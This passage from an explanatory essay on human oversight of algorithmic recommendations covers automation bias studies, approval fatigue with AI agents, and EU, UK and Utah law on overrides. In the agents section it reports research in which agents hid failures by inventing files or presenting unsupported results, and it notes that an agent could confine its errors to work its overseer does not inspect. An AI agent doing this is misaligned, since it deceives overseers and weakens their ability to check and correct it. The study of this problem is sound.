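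Participants who could change the model's recommendations did so 63 per cent of the time. Their predictions missed the true result by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for participants who had to accept the recommendations. The harm was small, but changes had little potential to improve predictions because participants had no information about the pupils beyond what the model had. They were also slightly less likely to change a recommendation when it was badly wrong.

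*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

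The first of these numbers is the relevant one for a hospital choosing between nurses with software and nurses without it. A hospital that already has the software and is deciding whether nurses may override it needs to know how nurses using the software compare with the software alone. That result depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 where the AI alone beat the people, and better than either by 0.46 where the people alone beat the AI.

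One of the experiments shows both patterns with equally accurate software. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the software was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the software 69 per cent. Users' overrides therefore added more errors than they removed. When the task was identifying birds, the software was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the software 90 per cent. The software was wrong in 27 cases out of 100 and people with the software in only 10, so users must have corrected at least 17 of the software's 27 errors.

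Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the software. If so, a user's overall accuracy is a useful guide to the quality of her overrides when she and the system work from the same information, as in the bird and review tasks, but a much poorer guide when she has private information. The car-parts buyers, for example, lost money on older products but still beat the software on new ones.

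### How far the results apply to newer systems

Most of the systems in these studies were much simpler than those in use at the end of 2026. The bail algorithm added up points, and the meta-analysis covers experiments only up to mid-2023. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a doctor should overrule a current language model.

By the same arithmetic, overrides are likely to become harder to justify as systems improve, unless users become more selective. Angelova and colleagues tested this by replacing the court's algorithm with a more sophisticated machine-learning model that used the same inputs. The rate of missed hearings and new arrests fell by another 0.4 percentage points, and the share of judges who did worse than the software rose from 90 to 95 per cent.

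The value of private information, however, depends on what the system receives as well as how well it reasons. A stronger model still would not detect the catheter from the same records, but a model that could also process images might detect it in a photograph of the patient. A deployer that upgrades its software should therefore test overrides again, because the old results may no longer hold.

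To find out whether doctors' deviations from an AI model's recommendations help patients, a hospital has to know how the model's own answers would have turned out. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article about how people describe AI, recommends measuring AI alone, people alone and people with AI. It describes a study in which nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected disease of the heart muscle, with and without help from an experimental medical language model. Comparing those two conditions can show whether the model helps the doctors, but not whether their deviations improve on its answers.

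### What accuracy leaves out

Whether an override counts as an improvement depends on what the deployer measures. In Zalando's first experiment, the managers' price cuts greatly increased revenue but reduced profit. A company trying to win customers might have considered the same overrides an improvement.

In public services, the system often predicts only part of what matters. The Allegheny score estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home, or that someone will report the family again. Hotline staff's decision whether to investigate now also depends on what the caller says, whether there was a recent investigation and how many investigators are available. A staff member who fully trusts a high score may still decline to send someone because a colleague visited the family last week. A study that treated the score as the right answer would record this decision as a mistake.

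The same problem arises when a doctor deviates because of a patient's values. If a cancer patient prefers a shorter but more comfortable life, a study that measures only survival will count the deviation as an error.

Bail decisions are unusually easy to study because the law in that city gave judges a single aim: to release most people while keeping missed hearings and new arrests low. At sentencing, a judge may lawfully pursue several aims, while an algorithm may predict an outcome relevant to only one of them. If she departs from a risk score to give a young defendant a chance at rehabilitation, his later arrest does not prove that her decision was wrong.

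Users can also appeal to unmeasured values to excuse poor judgment, so these appeals are worth checking where the data allow. Hoffman and colleagues examined whether managers had made exceptions for people who would leave sooner but work faster, and found no sign of this at the companies that recorded output per hour. Angelova and colleagues examined whether the weaker judges had given up some accuracy for racial fairness. They compared how often each judge released white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap in release rates than the algorithm, and these tended to be the more accurate judges.

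## Do users deviate when the system is wrong?

Users can override the system to correct an error only if they notice that something is wrong. When they accept a wrong recommendation, the record looks the same as when they accept a correct one, so these errors are hard to find afterwards. Researchers therefore often study them by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

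### How a right to refuse goes unused

Even if the hospital tells its nurses that they may withhold the fluids whenever they think best, the man with the dialysis catheter may still get them.

The alert reaches the nurse before she has formed her own view, and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. She reads "sepsis" and takes his low blood pressure and fast pulse as confirmation, although bleeding could cause both. If the last fifty alerts were right, she also has little reason to look for a flaw in this one, and may never notice the catheter below his collarbone. If she does notice it, she has to ask him about it or ring his clinic while other patients wait. After years of relying on alerts, she may also be out of practice at working out what a catheter means for his treatment.

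The hospital has not restricted the nurse at any of these points. She can also go wrong when there is no alert. Bengio and colleagues note that users of older automated systems, in aviation for example, both acted on wrong advice and overlooked problems the system had failed to flag. She would make the second mistake if she paid less attention to a feverish patient because the software had issued no alert about him.

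### Mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

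| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images the system had labelled wrongly. The table compares results after wrong suggestions with results after right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap may exist because right suggestions improved accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

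*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They examined 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The software had missed the cancer in 14 cases. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the software.

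Readers did much better when the software marked a healthy breast as suspicious. In these 14 cases, the median share that they correctly cleared rose from 21 per cent without the software to 39 per cent with it. One explanation is that readers can examine and dismiss a spot the software has marked, but have no particular spot to check when it fails to mark one. Low suspicion scores may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked when they worked alone. Only two did so with the software, although it had marked three places, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100.

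Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with the software and 0.47 times without it. This difference is small compared with the drop in detection, so readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them. The study was a small pilot, and the software was wrong in almost half of the cases, far more often than it would be in routine screening.

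Focusing on a smaller area helps when the software marks the right place. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* cites another study, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to specialists in finding cancer. Software can therefore help radiologists find more cancers while making the ones it misses harder for them to catch.

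### Doctors with language models

A language model gives reasons as well as an answer, which might make its errors easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

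Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases where the advice was flawed, the second group scored about 28 points lower on those cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of each group chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

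Doctors also accepted errors from a newer model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained to use AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Doctors who saw only the recommendations scored 7.6 points lower than those who also saw cues about how far to trust each one, so they had accepted at least some errors that they were able to catch.

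Doctors are better at resisting wrong advice when they judge that the sources cited for it don't support it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI assistant's answer with the medical sources it cited. The doctors rated whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong. Doctors who thought no source supported the wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in 8 of 23.

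These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. Doctors who already believed the wrong answer may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result is a reason for caution about treating citations as a safeguard, as many people do, because a real source can appear to support a wrong conclusion.

Some users resist wrong advice well. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of those errors (one in ten) met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. This probably overstates how well the pathologists resisted wrong advice, because the 12 include only cases in which their accuracy fell, and they would have got some of the other cases wrong without AI.

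### Better software and less effort

The nurse's attention depends partly on how good the alerts are. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that improving a system can make the final decisions worse, because its users stop checking.

In his model, users weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Suppose a correct decision is worth 100 points to the user, and a thorough check always reveals the right answer but takes effort equivalent to 20 points. If the software is right 75 per cent of the time, she can expect 75 points if she accepts its advice and 100 − 20 = 80 if she checks, so she checks everything and makes no errors. If the software improves to 85 per cent, accepting is worth 85 points and checking is still worth 80, so she stops checking and 15 decisions in 100 are wrong. At 99 per cent she still doesn't check, but only one decision in 100 is wrong. The final decisions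 are worst when the software is good enough to discourage checking but still makes many errors.

The example assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is unrealistic. It also assumes that the nurse cares about errors as much as the patient does. If she has to do the work of checking but the patient suffers most of the harm from a mistake, she may stop checking even sooner.

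Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview. Their only task was to identify applicants with strong maths skills, and he knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's maths. He randomly gave recruiters no AI or one of three systems, told them how accurate theirs was, and paid a bonus for accuracy. They had 12 practice applications, eight of them with the AI, and the other 32 counted. These are his estimates:

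| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly put in more effort, spending about 50 per cent more time on each application than those with the better one, although they did not click on significantly more information. The evidence that they also made better decisions is much weaker. The difference between 75 and 74 per cent could easily be due to chance, and on a ten-point measure that included the recruiters' confidence, the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

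The table also only partly fits the paper's title. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85 per cent system without looking would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. The recruiters who used it were right 74 per cent of the time, so their deviations must have replaced more right answers than wrong ones. Even with near-perfect software, recruiters rejected about 15 per cent of the advice. People who make less effort may therefore follow more advice and also choose badly when to deviate.

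Other research supports the idea that people check less when checking is harder. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when corrections took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more when outputs are harder to verify independently. In the nurse's case, finding a dialysis history in the record would take seconds, but calling another clinic could take half an hour.

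### Fading skill

Extra time does not help a user who can no longer judge the case herself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as a machine does more, but they still have to take over when it fails, often in unusual and difficult cases.

Bengio and colleagues, like Buijsman and colleagues, hold that autonomy depends on competence. A nurse who cannot tell whether the fluids are dangerous is still allowed to refuse them, but she cannot judge well when to do so.

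The most direct evidence Bengio and colleagues cite is a study of clinicians who had used AI to help detect tumours. After three months, their ability to find tumours without it was about 6 per cent lower. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools reported less critical thinking. That study relied on self-assessment, and people who think less critically may use AI more. Bengio and colleagues describe this research as nascent and say there is little long-term evidence on whether such changes last. They call the idea that individual losses could add up to wider effects on society "highly speculative".

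### What a low override rate means

Most deployers cannot plant errors or track their staff's eye movements. Many can count overrides, but they can learn little from the count alone. For example, early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results from the Polish system that sorted jobseekers into three categories.

In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted it changed. The low rate of deviation may therefore not mean that the categories were nearly always right. AlgorithmWatch attributes it mainly to clerks' lack of time, and also to fear of their supervisors.

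HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, but others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the category to what the jobseeker expected. Clerks may have been able to adjust the category without an override. During the interview, they had to translate a jobseeker's account of her main obstacle to finding work into one of 22 set answers, and those answers fed into the score. A clerk who picked answers with a category in mind would have used her judgment without leaving a record that she disagreed with the system.

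We can't tell from the override rate alone how well the clerks chose which results to override. If they overrode 10 results in 1,000, they could have caught all 10 of the system's errors, or caught 10 of 200 and left 190 people in the wrong category. To find out, someone has to check which recommendations were wrong, as researchers did in Allegheny County.

Such evidence is scarce in public administration. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that researchers still know little about how systems behave inside the organisations that use them.

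### Agents that ask for approval

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and may ask a person for permission before some of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who are asked repeatedly develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Suppose a hospital agent drafts orders, referrals and messages, and asks a nurse to approve 40 of them an hour. Spending a minute on each would take 40 minutes of every hour. If 1 request in 400 is harmful, she sees a harmful one about every ten hours, after hundreds she could safely have approved without checking. She can refuse any request, so she nominally has far more control than a nurse who gets one sepsis alert a day.

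Each request is also harder to judge than a single alert. Whether an action is safe can depend on what the agent has already done and what it plans to do next, and the record may grow faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who cope by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or by assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The person approving requests usually also wants the task finished, and every refusal delays it.

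Careless approvals may then affect the agent itself, because developers use people's reactions to train and evaluate models. If they count a tired user's approval as success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those parts of its work. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by making up files or presenting unsupported results.

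Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. To the objection that better-aligned agents will need less supervision, they answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that regulations require oversight now.

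Their argument is plausible, but they do not measure how quickly the quality of approvals declines. Much of their evidence comes from older automation and chatbots, and the evidence on agents is mostly early studies and programmers' own accounts. A hospital could reduce the problem by asking for approval only where a mistake would be serious, but it would then have to trust the agent with everything else.

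### Users who reject good advice

People who worry about automation bias can overlook the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, which may do more harm when the system is usually right. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the doctor was wrong and the assistant was right in 171 decisions. The doctors switched to the right answer in 110 of them, but not in the other 61. They gave up a right answer when the assistant was wrong in only 17 decisions. The assistant still raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, but they would have gained more if they had trusted it more often.

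Trials of general chatbots also suggest that doctors leave good advice unused. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 doctors in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which access to a model improved doctors' performance, but doctors with the model did not reliably beat the model alone. These results do not show how often doctors read a correct answer and rejected it, because some may have asked the wrong question or not asked at all.

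Medication warnings are the most familiar example of users rejecting most of a system's advice. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, high doses and harmful drug interactions, and doctors in many hospitals override most of these warnings. We can't tell from a high override rate alone, any more than from a low one, whether doctors are judging the warnings well. Suppose 95 of 100 warnings concern risks that the doctor already knows about and has good reason to accept. Overriding those 95 could be excellent judgment, but she could also override 95 without reading them, including all five that mattered.

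The second pattern is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop responding to them. A user may have nothing against algorithms but have learned that a particular warning seldom matters and takes time to read. Her behavior can look like algorithm aversion, but it needs a different remedy, because persuading her to trust software more would not make the warnings more useful.

One nurse can make both errors in the same shift. She may dismiss thirty medication warnings because the last few hundred were irrelevant, then start the fluids recommended by a sepsis alert because the last fifty sepsis alerts were right. Relying on her experience with each system is sensible in most cases, but she can't learn from it that this patient is on dialysis.

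## What power to override the law gives users

Even if the nurse notices the dialysis catheter, she needs the authority to withhold the fluids. Several recent laws require that someone be able to reject an AI system's output. They differ on whether that must be the person using the system, and on whether an employer may punish someone for rejecting the output.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on deployers and on "providers", its term for the companies that develop AI systems. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, policing and courts.

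The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people whom the deployer assigns to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
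- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

For a sepsis alert, the provider might have to tell the hospital that the model has no data on treatment given at other clinics. The provider would also have to give the nurse, if she is the overseer, a way to close the alert and enter another plan. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias looks weaker, because awareness may not change what people do. In the Pakistani trial, doctors trained in critical evaluation still accepted errors.

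Article 14 specifies what the provider's system must allow, and the hospital chooses who oversees it, so the article does not clearly give the nurse a personal right to refuse. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and activities when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. A hospital could therefore assign oversight to the intensive care physicians and instruct nurses to follow every alert until a physician cancels it.

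If the hospital named the nurse as overseer but forbade her to override anything, it would probably breach Article 26, since she would lack the necessary authority. But neither article protects her from discipline if she overrides the alert anyway. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, which would help her if she reported the hospital but not if she only withheld the fluids. National laws and collective agreements can fill this gap, because the Act allows them to give workers more protection when their employers use AI (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

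Spain's VioGén lets police officers raise its risk level but not lower it, which may conflict with Article 14. The Act's high-risk list includes police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, so VioGén is probably covered if its scoring method counts as AI. Article 14 refers to reversing an output in "any particular situation", which seems to include lowering a risk level. Spain could reply that the rule is an appropriate and proportionate form of oversight, or that someone more senior can lower the level. Courts have not yet settled whether either answer is sufficient.

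The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This makes following the system harder than overriding it, since one doubtful reviewer can block action. But the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt its police, even though a police mistake can lead to an innocent person being detained, as happened in Detroit.

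Deployers must also monitor their systems, suspend use if they have reason to think one presents a serious risk, and keep the logs it generates for at least six months. The logs could help an inquiry establish what a system recommended, although a log of outputs would not necessarily show what the nurse saw on her screen or why she disagreed. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

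EU lawmakers postponed these high-risk duties in July 2026, and none applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Those products may include a hospital's sepsis software, if it counts as a medical device.

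### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies, and it gives rights to the person affected by a decision. Under Article 22, that person has a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. As the National Law Review explains, this right has exceptions, for example where the person consents or a contract makes the decision necessary. In both cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

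The word "solely" encourages the evasion that Green describes, in which someone approves whatever the system produces. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, made that tactic riskier with its 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case.

Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a consumer who was refused credit because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. He asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase his data. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, since the lender was free to lend to him anyway. The CJEU disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that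 a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

Whether a decision was automated therefore depends on how much the score determines the outcome in practice, even if a loan officer is formally free to overrule it. Suppose two banks let their officers overrule a score. At one, officers approve 30 per cent of low-scoring applicants after looking at their income and debts. At the other, they approve 1 per cent. The second bank draws more strongly on the score, although its rules are the same. The court did not set a percentage, so a bank whose approval rate falls between these two cannot be sure whether its decisions count as automated.

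A test based on practice has a weakness too, because a low override rate does not show whether officers check the scores. A bank worried about the law could also encourage a few pointless overrides to make its officers appear independent. The judgment concerned a score that one company calculated and another used for a contract, so it is unclear how far the judgment extends to a hospital that follows its own alert.

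Cases without any human involvement are easier. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, with no human intervention. Uber said it would appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

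The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can do so in regulations.

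The British test depends on what the human contributed, whereas the SCHUFA test depends on how much weight the score carried. They will often lead to the same result, since an officer who approves every score without reading the file fails both. The results could differ if an officer studied each file for ten minutes and still followed the score 99 times in 100. Her work might count as meaningful involvement in Britain, while an EU court might conclude that the bank drew strongly on the score.

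EU and British law differ more in their consequences than in their tests. In the EU, a solely automated decision with significant effects is unlawful unless an exception applies. British law now allows most such decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British company therefore loses less by admitting that no human was involved, which may reduce the incentive to hire people to rubber-stamp decisions.

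### Protection for people who override

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gives users the clearest protection. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organise work through apps. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions about workers, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do so, "including for overriding automated decisions". The directive also protects those staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work.

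Suppose an app recommends closing a courier's account because he cancelled six deliveries in a day, and the employee who reviews the case learns that his bicycle was stolen. She may keep the account open, and the platform may not punish her for it. She is protected even if the courier turns out to have lied, because she has still exercised her function. The platform could presumably act against a reviewer who never opened the files.

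The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The courier can request an explanation and a review, and the platform must answer the request within two weeks. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

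A reviewer who overrides a platform's algorithm could find it hard to prove that the platform punished her for it. When a platform dismisses a courier who has used his rights under the directive, the courier only has to establish facts that suggest a link between the two, and the platform must then generally prove that it had another reason. That rule covers people who work through the platform, but it does not clearly cover an office employee such as the reviewer. If she is dismissed, she may have to prove the reason herself unless national law helps her.

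Drivers who can decline the rides an app offers them are also users. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. The directive forbids platforms to use automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers with employee status, but it gives no one an explicit right to refuse a ride without losing rating points. It gives its strongest protection to the people who review the algorithm's decisions about drivers.

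In most of the EU, these rights were not yet in national law when the deadline passed on 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had fully transposed the directive, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of it. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a reviewer in Berlin who overrides a platform's algorithm still depends on ordinary German employment law.

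Some workers could even lose protections they already have. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions have warned that other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. The directive forbids governments to use it as a reason to lower the general level of protection.

### Utah's draft on clinical AI

Utah has gone furthest in defining what a human reviewer must do, though so far only in a draft. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, working with Representative Dave Shallenberger, published the draft on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its provisions and notes that the office calls the text "not set in stone".

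The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what the system does before a clinician decides:

- **Assistive** systems draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, and take no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision".
- **Directive** systems carry out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol.
- **Integrated autonomous** systems diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review".

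The sepsis software is assistive if the nurse has to start the fluids herself, and directive if it starts the pump and she checks afterwards. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. The agreement would come with regular audits and could not waive malpractice liability.

Meaningful review requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. The draft names five practices that do not count. In a hospital that used AI to order fluids, they might look like this:

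| What does not count as meaningful review | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Checking a sample of outputs | A physician reads one fluid order in twenty |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | A physician reads the order once the fluids are running |
| Confirming only that the system ran or a form is complete | A nurse ticks a box to show that the alert fired |
| Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it | The order takes effect after two minutes unless a nurse cancels it |
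| Review by someone with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | A physician has two hours to approve 300 orders, or 24 seconds for each |

The draft excludes orders that go ahead by default, which means a power to stop the machine is not enough. Silence can't count as agreement, so a nurse who is busy with another patient has not approved an order by failing to stop it. The draft also excludes overloaded reviewers. This makes workload part of the legal test, which neither Article 14 nor Article 22 does explicitly. But the draft doesn't specify a number of seconds or outputs, so hospitals would have to guess how much time is enough until a regulator or a court told them.

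A hospital would have to record in writing the version and class of each AI tool it runs and which patients the tool covers. It would also have to record who may act on the tool's output, when a clinician must review or overrule it, whom to notify when the tool fails, and who is legally responsible. The state would enforce this through the hospital's licence. A written rule might have settled the disagreement between Melissa Beebe, the Californian nurse, and her employer about whether she could override a sepsis alert.

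The hospital also could not require use of the tool as a condition "of licensure, participation, payment, coverage, or employment". A nurse could therefore decline to use the sepsis software without losing her job. The ban does not clearly stop the hospital from punishing her for using the software and disagreeing with it, though it would seem odd to allow that when she may decline to use it at all. The hospital might also say that it was enforcing its sepsis treatment protocol rather than requiring her to use a tool. To close this gap, the final text would have to protect users who reject an output as well as those who decline to use the software.

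Under the draft's malpractice rules, neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself breach the standard of care, which is the care the law expects from a competent professional. A clinician who acts on a wrong output would be presumed to have met that standard if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could rebut the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error.

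Suppose the nurse gives the fluids and the man's lungs fill. If he had no visible catheter and there was no mention of dialysis in his record, the presumption would probably protect her. If she could see the catheter, his lawyer would have a good argument that a reasonable nurse would have stopped. The rule gives her a legal reason to look at the patient and to deviate from the recommendation when she finds a warning sign such as the catheter.

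When a clinician has only a vague suspicion that an alert is wrong, however, she has a legal incentive to follow it. If she follows a wrong alert whose error was hidden, she starts with a presumption in her favour. If she rejects an alert that turns out to be right, she has no equivalent presumption, only the rule that not using AI is not negligent in itself. This incentive is defensible where tests have shown that the alerts are better than clinicians' vague suspicions, but the presumption does not depend on any such test.

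The presumption does not protect the hospital or the developer, including for how they select, configure, deploy or monitor the system. For systems that act before a clinician reviews them, the draft treats whoever controls the system as a health care provider, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of those in control. This fits the aim in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* of putting responsibility "where the real decision was made". These rules would make it harder for a hospital to use its nurses as a moral crumple zone.

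### Authority on paper and on the ward

In Poland's job centres, advisers were short of time and some managers forbade them to change a jobseeker's category. Under the AI Act, such a ban would probably put the agency in breach, provided it had assigned oversight to those advisers. Articles 14 and 26 would still not protect an adviser who changed a category against orders. A rule like the Platform Work Directive's would protect her, but it would not give her more time. Under Utah's definition, a review without enough time would not count as a review, but Utah's draft contains little about what happens to someone who disagrees.

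Real discretion therefore requires at least a ban on reprisals against the person who overrides and a definition of human review that excludes reviews done in a hurry or without the facts. None of these laws fully combines the two. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both EU laws neglect the quality of human oversight and how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. That criticism is fair, although regulators could build on Article 26's requirement of "necessary support", for example by treating an impossible caseload as a lack of support.

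Even with both protections, overseers may miss errors because of automation bias. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides and use patterns of disagreement to improve their systems. That would help, but a record of overrides leaves out the wrong recommendations that everyone accepted. Unless regulators require tests with known errors, as Green proposes, a legal duty of oversight could become another excuse for using a flawed system.

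The lack of a personal right to override for every user is not always a defect. If nurses' overrides harm more patients than they help, a hospital should be able to move the authority to someone who decides better, and the AI Act allows this. But someone with that authority has to be available when it is needed. If the only physician who can cancel the sepsis order is in surgery until four in the morning, nobody can stop the fluids in time, even if the hospital has followed its own chart of responsibilities.

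## What it costs a user to deviate

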